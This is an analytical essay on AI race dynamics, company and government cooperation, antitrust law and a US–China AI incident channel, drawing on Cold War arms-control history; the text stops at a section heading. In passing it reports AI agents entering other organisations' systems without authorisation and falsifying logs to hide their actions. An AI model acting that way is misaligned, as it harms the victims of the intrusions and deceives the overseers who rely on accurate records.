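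*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models races between states, finds that a state that is behind will leave a risky technology unused until it catches up if the two states are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. The danger grows when the loser of the race can cause a disaster too. In the no-information version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, if each side regards losing as no better than a disaster, and the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, both sides choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner's mattered. Each side's precautions slow it down, while its rival shares the benefit. AI better fits the case where the loser's precautions matter too, since an agent can escape from the second-best company as well as the best.

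### An experiment with people

Few researchers have tested these ideas on people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 participants online and paired them, each playing a company. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further one. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split it.

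Unsafe choices increased a player's risk of a setback, in which a winner or tied player lost everything they had earned. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and a player reached it only by choosing unsafe development in every round.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent did not behave more safely than those facing 60 per cent, and a separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

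The more interesting results come from unplanned analyses. Among participants who had just played safe and were level with their opponent, the odds of choosing unsafe development were almost twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it. People who were ahead tended to play more safely and people who were behind less so, but this result barely passed the usual test for statistical significance in one version of the analysis and failed it in another, so the paper's title overstates the evidence.

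The design also limits what the experiment can show about fear of holding back alone. In each round, two players earned 2 each if both chose unsafe development and 1 each if both chose safe development. Only the risk of a setback gave them a reason to prefer joint restraint, and each player bore that risk separately. Players could see what their opponent had just chosen, but they could punish an unsafe choice only by choosing unsafe development too. Older experiments on contests have found that people take more risks when this helps them get ahead of others, but those experiments rarely involved a repeated race in which dangers build up. The evidence that people respond to unsafe conduct with unsafe conduct of their own is therefore suggestive, and nobody knows whether it applies to company boards or governments.

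### Five conditions for company cooperation

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, identified five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. One is trust, which is *p*, and each of the other four corresponds to a payoff in the two games.

| Condition | What it means | Change to the trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the others to cooperate | Raises *p* |
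| Shared upside | Joint restraint brings large gains | Both hold back: 4 becomes 5 |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone costs little | Holds back alone: 0 becomes 1 |
| Low advantage | Racing alone gains little | Races alone: 3 becomes 2 |
| Shared downside | A race is bad for everyone | Both race: 2 becomes 1 |

Each one-point change lowers the confidence needed from two thirds to one half, so in this example reducing the loss from holding back alone works as well as reducing the reward for cheating.

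Trust has not grown much since 2019. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but Anthropic then cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over alleged misuse of its data. In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but the terms OpenAI published two months later gave them less. A competitor that saw this would have reason to doubt the next such promise.

The shared downside of a race has become much easier to see. In 2019 the worst outcomes were mostly hypothetical. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and the heads of several leading AI companies were saying publicly that development should slow down. It is less clear whether they all think a race is bad for their own companies as well as for the world.

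The shared benefit of a slower race is harder to judge because the evidence is mainly what executives say. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Altman accepted that safety measures have significant costs and said that pacing would be "well worth this cost". No company has published figures on what it expects to gain.

The fear of holding back alone looks like the biggest obstacle to cooperation. Askell and colleagues warned that close competitors would find it harder to cooperate, and the leading American AI companies are now close enough that customers can switch between them. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and if one slowed down alone before its sale, investors could prefer the other. OpenAI eased some of that pressure on itself by saying it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

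Askell and colleagues expected customers, regulators and courts to reduce the advantage a company gains by cutting corners, as they do in the drug industry. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could have that effect if the state wins. Competitors also copy improvements within months, so a company that cheats may not stay ahead for long.

Competition can make products safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models businesses that build on the same language model, such as travel agencies with chatbots, and compete partly by reducing its errors. In this analysis, they spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits, but the company that supplies the language model may spend too little because its customers keep part of the benefit. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the subject of the pacing debate. A travel agency loses customers when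 its chatbot gives bad advice, but most victims of an AI-designed pathogen would never have been customers of the company responsible.

### Pledges to pause and to pace

A company can hold back unilaterally, or it can commit to hold back if its rivals do the same. Only the conditional commitment protects it from holding back alone, provided it can tell whether its rivals have met the condition.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral pledge to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough. The removal fits a fear of being the only one to hold back, because such a pledge puts a company at a greater disadvantage as competition grows. But it would also fit a loss of interest in pausing. One way to tell the two apart is to see whether Anthropic accepts a mutual limit that outsiders can check.

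In July the letter "Pacing the Frontier" raised the question with the whole industry. A letter can help rivals discover a shared concern, which Askell and colleagues consider important for starting cooperation, but it doesn't oblige any company to slow down.

In September, Amodei proposed that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did, but he wanted the leading companies to coordinate limits on the pace of development, with help from the American government and other democracies. Evaluators would delay Anthropic's work much less than a pause would, so it could admit them without waiting for others, and OpenAI promised to follow.

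He also listed possible agreements between rival governments, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons;
2. tests of models before release, for example for cyber risks;
3. a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves;
4. a substantial slowdown of all AI development, or even a pause.

The order roughly follows how much a government would lose by being the only one to comply. A country that gives up AI-designed bioweapons loses little if its rival cheats, but one that pauses all development could fall months behind. Huamani and Chan report Amodei's argument that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. If he is right, a speed limit needs less trust than a pause. But it would be harder to monitor, because inspectors would have to measure how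 much an AI system was contributing to its successor. Under a full pause, large data centres would have no training to do.

Altman and Musk supported slowing down, which is weaker than committing to slow down if others do. Altman said that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be", but competitors cannot check whether OpenAI has slowed down, because nobody else knows how fast it would have gone. A usable commitment would specify which companies have to join, what activity they limit, when the limits start and what evidence would release everyone from the deal.

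The start date matters because two conditional promises can leave both sides waiting. If Anthropic promises to slow down once OpenAI does, and OpenAI promises the same in return, both can keep racing without breaking their promises. Fernández Domingos and Han modelled a related problem that arises when players copy their opponent's last move. If one starts safely and the other unsafely, they swap roles every round and never settle on joint restraint.

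Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, disagreed with the calls for a slowdown. Companies well ahead of Meta could still slow down somewhat before it overtook them, so his refusal limits how much they can slow down and for how long. The same reasoning led Amodei to limit an American slowdown to the size of the lead over China. Zuckerberg's refusal would ruin a deal only on the strictest view, in which one company outside it is enough to do so, as in the example with five competitors.

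A company that holds back first may also change what its rivals do. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model of an AI race in which one company's credible commitment to slower, safer work leads its competitors to slow down too, because they no longer have to hurry as much. The commitment has to be credible, and a pledge that a company can delete from its own policy document, as Anthropic did, gives competitors little reason to slow down. The prediction also depends on the game, since in a prisoner's dilemma without detection, a rival would respond to a credible promise of restraint by racing.

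### Competition law: reason or excuse

Companies sometimes say that competition law prevents them from working together on safety. In the United States, the main statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, applies to agreements between competitors, so a company may slow down on its own. Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit production without considering possible benefits. For most other cooperation, including joint research and technical standards, they weigh the harm to competition against the gains.

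An agreement among AI companies to delay their next models could count as an output restriction under antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists such restrictions among the main legal concerns about this kind of collaboration, along with price fixing, market allocation and exchanges of competitively sensitive information. A safety motive might not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

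Conditional commitments carry some legal risk even before anyone accepts them. American regulators have pursued companies for publicly inviting a competitor to end a price war, and an offer to delay a model if a rival does the same has a similar form. A company's lawyers therefore have some reason to discourage the type of promise that best addresses the fear of holding back alone.

Much of the cooperation that safety researchers want is easier to defend under antitrust law because it does not require companies to agree on prices or release dates. Companies can warn each other about jailbreaks, test each other's models and develop common evaluation methods. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission accepted in their 2000 guidelines that collaboration between competitors can benefit consumers, and they held that position until 2024. Companies still have to be careful about what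 they exchange, because a warning about a dangerous flaw that included a release schedule would help a competitor's sales staff as well as its safety team.

Felstead argues that the fear of a lawsuit can deter companies even when it is unfounded. In 2024, Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits, which suggests the uncertainty was real. Felstead proposes clearer guidance or new legislation modelled on existing rules for joint research and information sharing.

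Competition law, however, now looks more like an excuse than a reason for not sharing warnings, tests and evaluators. Six competitors signed an agreement to share warnings in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models the same year. Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. A binding agreement on the pace of development does carry enough legal risk to justify caution, and Amodei wanted Washington to give the leading companies waivers.

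Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, opposed the waivers, objecting that a few powerful companies from one country would be setting the rules for everyone else. Cohere competes with those companies, so he has an interest in the outcome, but competition law exists partly because companies that agree to slow down can also keep out challengers and charge more. A waiver limited to specific safety measures, with government supervision and an end date, would reduce that danger. A legislated limit would avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal.

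A waiver would also show which companies had been using the law as an excuse. It would remove the legal risk of an agreement but not the commercial risk of being the only company to keep it. A company that still refused would have to explain whether it wanted better monitoring of its competitors or did not want to slow down at all.

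## Accidents, shared danger and political change as openings for cooperation

A frightening accident or crisis can bring rivals together after years of fruitless argument. In the trust dilemma, a scare lowers what each side expects from a mutual race, so each needs less confidence in the other before it holds back. For a scare to have this effect on two governments, three things have to be true:

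1. Both think the danger threatens them.
2. Neither can remove it alone.
3. The remedy costs little freedom of action.

A government may do nothing if it thinks only its rival is in danger, and it doesn't need a partner if it can protect itself alone. It may also prefer to live with the danger if the remedy would take away its control over decisions it cares about.

### The Washington–Moscow hotline

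During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive because officials had to translate, encode and telegraph them. Khrushchev broadcast his decision to withdraw the missiles from Cuba on Moscow radio, partly to save time. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals, which began working on 30 August. It carried typed messages rather than speech, which gave the leaders time to think and reduced the risk of mistranslation.

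The hotline met all three conditions. A misunderstanding could have destroyed both countries, and neither could build a two-way line by itself. Neither leader had to answer a message, believe it or do what the other leader asked.

In disarmament talks earlier in 1962, both governments had already proposed better communication between leaders, and the crisis made the proposal urgent.

President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, he told the Soviets that the American aircraft flying towards it were going to help. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft, and because of the message they did not have to guess their purpose.

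### The warning centre that never opened

In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a rocket off the coast of Norway and thought it might be an American missile. The alarm reached President Yeltsin before the operators established that the rocket was harmless. It carried scientific instruments, and Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

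Russia's warning system had decayed since the Soviet Union broke up, and a false alarm in Moscow could have killed millions of Americans. In September 1998 Presidents Yeltsin and Clinton agreed to share data on missile launches. In June 2000 Clinton and President Putin signed an agreement for a permanent centre in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would sit together and compare what their countries' satellites and radars had detected. If one side's screens showed an attack and the other's did not, the officers could look for a fault.

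The centre never opened. The two governments could not agree on whether Russia would tax equipment the United States brought in, or on who would be liable if an American contractor caused damage or injury. The United States wanted exemptions like those in its programme for dismantling Soviet weapons, and Russia would not grant them. Relations then worsened over American missile defences. Later presidents on both sides talked of reviving the project but did not succeed.

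Like the hotline, the centre would have placed few limits on governments, since each would still have decided for itself whether it was under attack and how to respond. It met the second condition less well, because Russia could repair its own warning system and later built new radars and satellites.

A temporary centre did open in Colorado, where Russian and American officers shared warning data from late December 1999 to mid-January 2000 in case the change of date caused computers to fail. Russia had broken off military contacts earlier in 1999 over the war in Kosovo, but resumed them in time to take part. The fixed date probably helped, because both governments knew that a centre that opened in February would be useless. The comparison with the permanent centre is not exact, though, because a temporary centre on American soil raised no questions about Russian taxes or liability.

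The permanent centre had no such deadline, and five years had passed since the Norwegian rocket. A president can settle a tax dispute by overruling officials, but only if the project matters enough. So even a cheap remedy needs someone powerful to stay concerned about the danger until the legal terms are agreed.

### Near-accidents that changed little

The Cuban missile crisis was public and lasted for days, while many later nuclear scares ended within minutes. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) doubts that such near-accidents made governments much more open to arms control. His main example is Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for an attack.

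Events soon afterwards support his doubt. Later that month, the Soviet Union walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles as new American missiles began to arrive in West Germany, and the treaty took another four years. But President Reagan later wrote that he had been surprised to learn how much Soviet leaders feared an American attack, so the scare may have softened his approach. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the new Soviet leadership after 1985.

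An earlier false alarm had even less effect. In November 1979 a training tape made American warning computers show a large Soviet attack. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter about the danger. By early January the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and Carter had asked the Senate to postpone its vote on a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons.

Weisiger thinks leaders will reach an agreement only if they believe that failing to do so could be catastrophic. An accident that ends harmlessly can instead convince them that the safeguards worked. He argues that the longer nuclear weapons go unused, the harder it becomes to generate the concern that motivated negotiators during the Cold War.

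Leaders can also draw the wrong lesson from a full crisis. Weisiger suggests that after a nuclear crisis over Ukraine, Russian officials might conclude that nuclear threats work and that it is useful to keep the United States unsure about their arsenal. Even a government that wants an agreement may hide its interest, because its rival could demand a political concession in return. He thinks pressure from other countries and international organisations can help a little, since neither rival then has to ask first.

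A political thaw can also lead governments to set up warning channels, even without a recent scare. As their relations improved, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1987 to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The centres opened the following year and exchange notices of missile launches and other information.

### When doubt about a rival helps

In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Jane Vaynman offers a different explanation for the timing of agreements. She argues that political change inside a country makes its rivals less sure how it will behave, and that this doubt can open the way to arms control. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* gives changes of leader and social unrest as examples.

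By uncertainty, Vaynman means low confidence about whether the other side has strong reasons to cheat. A state that puts the chance at 10 or 90 per cent is fairly sure of its rival, and uncertainty is greatest at 50 per cent. She describes two paths towards that middle:

- **Hedging.** Two states trust each other enough to restrain themselves without a written agreement. When one becomes politically unstable, they write the restraint down and add light monitoring, such as regular reports.
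- **Risking.** Two states expect each other to cheat and therefore have no agreement. When change in one makes honesty more plausible, the other may try an agreement, but only with intrusive monitoring.

A hypothetical example shows why the monitoring differs. Suppose having no agreement is worth 0 to a state, while informal restraint is worth 10 if its rival is honest and −15 if the rival cheats. Light monitoring takes some resources but limits the damage from cheating, so the values become 8 and −7. Intrusive monitoring limits the damage further but also exposes secrets, so they become 4 and −2.

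| Chance that the rival would cheat | Informal restraint | Light monitoring | Intrusive monitoring | Best choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10% | 7.5 | 6.5 | 3.4 | Informal restraint |
| 30% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.2 | Light monitoring |
| 60% | −5 | −1 | 0.4 | Intrusive monitoring |
| 90% | −12.5 | −5.5 | −1.4 | No agreement |

A state hedges when its estimate of the chance that a rival would cheat rises from 10 to 30 per cent. If the estimate falls from 90 to 60 per cent, the state takes a risk, even though it still thinks its rival would probably cheat. Surprisingly, the argument implies that rivals can reach an agreement before they trust each other.

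Vaynman thinks that each side's doubts about the other's leaders probably helped to make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. In late 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers wrote about Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales, and his party's losses in the midterm elections. When Reagan and his advisers met in September 1987 to decide how much verification to demand, they disagreed about whether the new leaders in Moscow really meant to limit their weapons.

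The evidence for the American side of this account is stronger than for the Soviet side. Vaynman acknowledges that precise accounts of Soviet thinking are scarce, and a memo about Reagan's weakness does not show that Moscow thought him more willing to cooperate. Gorbachev may also have convinced Washington that he was sincere, in which case the treaty resulted from growing trust rather than doubt. But American officials who were confident in him would have had less need to argue about verification.

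Vaynman tests the argument with historical case studies and a new collection of about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. By that count, such agreements are only slightly more common than wars between states. Her broad definition includes measures to prevent accidental war and terms that winners imposed on a defeated enemy, such as the Treaty of Versailles. The imposed agreements are weaker evidence of why rivals choose to cooperate, since the loser had little choice.

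The American government's position at home shifted in late 2026. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that a growing number of technology outages had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, and that midterm voters in both parties had opposed unlimited growth of data centres. Officials in Beijing could reasonably have become less sure that he would keep rejecting limits. If Vaynman is right, that doubt might make China readier to try an agreement with the United States, but any limit on AI would need intrusive monitoring. Neither government has offered such monitoring, and the arrangement they have reached contains no limits.

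### The AI incident channel

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and the breach of the Australian health portal gave governments a new reason to talk, because AI agents had entered computers without their developers' authorisation. VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents in the Hugging Face attack also falsified logs to hide their actions. Such concealment could keep governments from warning their rivals, since they can't report incidents that their own companies have failed to notice.

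An AI agent that crossed from one rival's networks into the other's could look like a cyberattack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that it had not ordered the intrusion. He thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction. His example is hypothetical, and the known victims were an American company and the Australian government, so the danger was easier for American and Chinese leaders to put aside than the missiles in Cuba had been.

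The two governments arranged the channel through their trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism during its eighth round, shortly before Trump met Xi at the White House in September. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it. The incidents gave the governments a reason to set up a channel, but officials had a meeting at which to arrange it because relations were improving. The public record does not show whether the incidents or the improving relations mattered more.

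After the summit, the two governments published nearly the same terms but used different names for the technology. According to The Straits Times, China's foreign ministry announced a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a China–US AI Dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House referred to "SI incidents" and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported. The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) included this in its summary, but the Chinese text kept the term AI.

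The difference in wording matters little for talks, but it could affect whether officials report an incident. Few researchers would call the agents that attacked Hugging Face superintelligent, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting a similar accident could claim that the American text did not cover it.

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. He described the channel as a direct way for each country to alert the other to serious incidents. He gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

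Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked Trump to work with him to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said that safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" would be a good thing. When a reporter asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The next day he announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", again without details.

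It is less clear whether the officials' dialogue took place in November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for the 27th, but neither government appears to have announced a result. The newspaper also described the September commitment as one to meet in the last quarter of the year, so a December meeting might still be on time. Relations had worsened, however. On 30 November the United States warned its companies about growing risks in China, and Beijing accused it of "malicious smearing", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Trump and Xi still expected to meet in Miami in December.

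### What the two governments have not defined

The governments have not said publicly which incidents count. Stephen Wu, an investor whom The Straits Times quotes, asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify. Experts who spoke to VOA gave different answers:

| Expert | What the channel might cover |
|---|---|
| Paul Triolo | An AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country |
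| Kyle Chan | Serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital |
| Melanie Sisson | Accidents or unexpected behaviour during research, and deliberate attacks that use AI |

Officials would report an agent that entered a harmless website by mistake under Triolo's rule, but under Chan's they might report nothing until someone had been hurt. A low threshold gives earlier warning but would produce many more alerts, which officials may stop reading carefully. Sisson would send incidents that affect nuclear command systems straight to the two leaders.

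The public statements also do not specify who would send and receive alerts, or what would happen after one arrived, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo suggests that technical staff at existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies could handle the alerts. They would understand the incident better than diplomats, but they might lack the authority to call a president at night.

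Governments settled similar questions after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It lists the kinds of facility it covers and applies when radioactive material may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The country responsible must report when and where the accident happened and what it involved. Each government may decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

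An AI convention could copy that structure, including the exception for military systems. It would be harder to enforce, because an AI agent can work through computers in several countries and hide its origin, while instruments in other countries can detect fallout and help trace it to its source.

The third gap concerns what an alert has to disclose. Suppose Washington traces a serious intrusion to an AI agent in China and sees a 10 per cent chance that Beijing ordered it. Suppose also that Beijing would report a real accident 80 per cent of the time and would falsely report an attack as an accident 40 per cent of the time.

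If Washington receives an alert, the chance that it is facing an attack becomes

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.05

or 5 per cent. If it hears nothing, the chance rises to

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25

or 25 per cent. Once a channel exists, silence becomes alarming. Weisiger points out a temptation to use silence deliberately on the hotline that China already has with Washington. The more Americans stress its importance, the better a refusal to answer shows China's resolve.

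If Beijing always described its attacks as accidents, an alert would slightly raise the estimated chance that an incident was an attack, to 12 per cent. An alert is reassuring only if honest governments are more likely to send it than attackers are. Records of what the agent did would make lying harder, but they might also reveal how the agent works or which weaknesses it found on the other side. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two countries protect sensitive information.

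### Why both governments could accept it

Each government chooses what to share through the channel and need not accept binding commitments or monitoring. Trump could therefore agree to it and still refuse to integrate American and Chinese AI work. Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks. That confidence makes a leader less willing to accept limits on development, but warning the other country about an accident gives up almost none of the lead.

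Competition continued alongside the talks. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Bessent runs the Treasury and leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so he was arranging warnings with Beijing while helping to limit Chinese companies' access to computing power.

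China also gave up very little. It can warn Washington about an escaped agent without slowing its own developers or accepting the chip controls as permanent. It also takes part in the talks as one of two leading AI powers, which suits its government because it objects to the terms on which others ask it to slow down.

According to VOA, McGuire told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most that current relations could support. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. In their view, the channel substitutes for an agreement that was never available, so critics should compare it with having no contact at all.

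### Could a channel replace restraint?

A warning channel deals with an incident after it has started. Leaders who set one up can claim to have acted on AI safety, and voters frightened by the incidents may stop demanding limits. The channel could also make racing seem safer than it is. If it halved the harm from each incident but governments and companies relaxed so much that incidents tripled, total harm would rise by half.

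The hotline's history only partly supports this worry. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests on 5 August 1963, less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement, so the first step did not prevent the second. But both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, mostly underground, and the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986. The hotline and the test ban reduced particular dangers while the arms race continued, and nobody can show that the race would have been slower without them.

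American and Chinese leaders spoke more favourably about restraint in November than in September. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails when he agreed to the channel, but two months later he was promising joint ones. This is weak evidence that contact leads to further cooperation, because the outages and midterm elections in the same period could also explain the change, and the promise included no specifics. By then, companies had responded to the incidents with their own pledges on pace and outside evaluation, which went further than anything the two governments had agreed.

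Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic short-term goal was to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system. In a Caixin article, Gilad Abiri (2026) wants the US and China to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could impose these duties through its own laws, so neither would have to obey a common regulator. The duties would also address the main weakness of an incident channel, which is that nobody uses it until something has gone wrong. But Washington would have to bind its own companies, and Bessent has so far promised only to exchange good practice on testing.

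## Joint development and gains reserved for members

An incident channel gives its members little besides warnings, but a joint project can offer governments benefits they would want even if AI were harmless. These could include equipment none of them could afford alone, access to a technology, a share of the proceeds, or a vote on how to use the result.

A country's interest in joining a joint laboratory depends on what it would get by staying out. If the laboratory finds a way to keep AI systems under control and publishes it, everyone becomes safer, including countries that paid nothing. Each government then has a reason to free ride, letting others pay for the research. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups overcome free riding by giving contributors something that others don't get. Time on the laboratory's computers could be such a benefit, because members can refuse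 it to outsiders.

Suppose a group of countries will build an AI laboratory at a cost of 100, whether or not one more country joins. The table compares two possible new members.

| | Pays | Gain from published results | Gain from using the equipment | Value of joining | Value of staying out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Middle power | 10 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Leading power with its own equipment | 40 | 5 | 10 | −25 | 5 |

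Both countries gain 5 from the published results whether or not they join, so those results are no reason to join. The middle power joins because the gain reserved for members, 12, exceeds its payment of 10. The leading power would need something else worth more than 30. More equipment probably wouldn't be enough, but the leading power might value other countries' restraint, or supplies that only they can provide.

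### CERN

In 1953, twelve European countries signed the convention that founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They wanted accelerators that could compete with American ones, and few of them could have paid for one alone. Members contribute according to national income, and each has one vote on the council.

CERN's convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results. Non-member countries therefore also get the discoveries, and their physicists can take part in experiments. The benefits reserved for members are mainly the vote on what to build, most of the staff posts, and most of the contracts for their companies. In return, members contribute money and give up some of their plans for national laboratories, but they give up no control over weapons or industry. The promised benefits were easy to believe in because members could watch the machine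 being built and could leave if it disappointed them. Yugoslavia left in 1961 because of the cost.

The countries with the best equipment were the least eager to join CERN. Britain had the most advanced accelerators in Western Europe and stayed out of the provisional organisation set up in 1952, though it joined the permanent one. The United States encouraged the project without becoming a member. In 1993 Congress cancelled an American collider that would have been larger than any at CERN. The American government could no longer get such a machine at home, and four years later it agreed to contribute $531 million to CERN's next one.

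Particle physics had no product to sell and no obvious use in war, but a frontier AI model can be sold and can have military uses. A joint AI laboratory therefore could not avoid commerce and weapons merely by choosing its subject. If it published everything, as CERN does, it would also give outsiders the model that members had paid for.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 covers a technology with military uses. Under the treaty, more than 180 countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, members promise to help one another use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The five countries that had exploded a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons, but promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

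The five nuclear powers gained the most from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since it limited the number of their rivals and did not subject the five to compulsory inspection. The other members gave up the option of a bomb in return for help with reactors, medicine and training, and some assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs. For a country with no plans for nuclear power, that assurance probably mattered more than the technology.

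The offer of technology was credible because suppliers wanted to sell reactors anyway. The promise of disarmament was much weaker. It had no deadline and no one to enforce it, and many members complain that the nuclear powers have not kept it.

Nuclear suppliers did not always reserve their technology for countries that accepted the limits in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1992 the main exporters agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection, except for the five nuclear powers the treaty recognizes. In 2008 they also exempted India, which had never joined the treaty and had tested nuclear weapons. Each such exemption makes membership less valuable, because a country can hope to get the technology without accepting the limits.

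Sharing nuclear technology can also create the danger the treaty is meant to prevent. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that the link was overstated. Civilian programmes give a country more technical ability, but they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and let suppliers threaten to withdraw their help. Both effects are plausible, so the result of sharing probably depends on how much the recipient still needs its supplier.

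### Reagan's offer to share missile defences

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for defences against nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders feared that these defences would let the United States strike first without suffering retaliation. Reagan promised to share them. In a July 1986 letter to Gorbachev, he proposed a treaty under which a side that wanted to deploy defences would first have to offer a plan for sharing their benefits and eliminating ballistic missiles.

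At their summit in Reykjavik that October, Gorbachev told Reagan that he could not take the offer seriously because the United States would not even share oil equipment or dairy machinery. He wanted to confine the research to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, and the two men left without agreeing to the deep cuts in nuclear weapons they had been discussing.

Reagan may well have meant his promise to share the defences, but Gorbachev had good reasons to doubt it. The United States would test the defences first and share them years later, when someone else would be president and Congress might object. The technology did not exist yet. Sharing it would also have shown Soviet engineers how to defeat it, so American military officials would have had reason to resist. If sharing was worth 10 to Moscow and Gorbachev saw a 5 per cent chance that it would happen, the promise was worth only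 0.5.

Neither side gained from Reagan's offer to share missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible only after Gorbachev stopped making it conditional on limits to missile defence. The United States had more success in the early 1960s, when it gave Moscow its design for preventing unauthorised nuclear detonations, so Moscow did not have to rely on a promise.

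At their first summit, in Geneva in 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev backed international work on nuclear fusion, which led to ITER, an experimental reactor in southern France. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in 2006. Members make most of the parts at home and share the resulting intellectual property, so each gains industrial experience that outsiders do not get. ITER shows that the United States and China can belong to the same project when a commercial product is decades away. But the project has been slow, and in 2024 its managers delayed the start of research to 2034. Such a schedule would not suit an AI laboratory, because its chips would be obsolete before it trained its first model.

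### A "CERN for AI"

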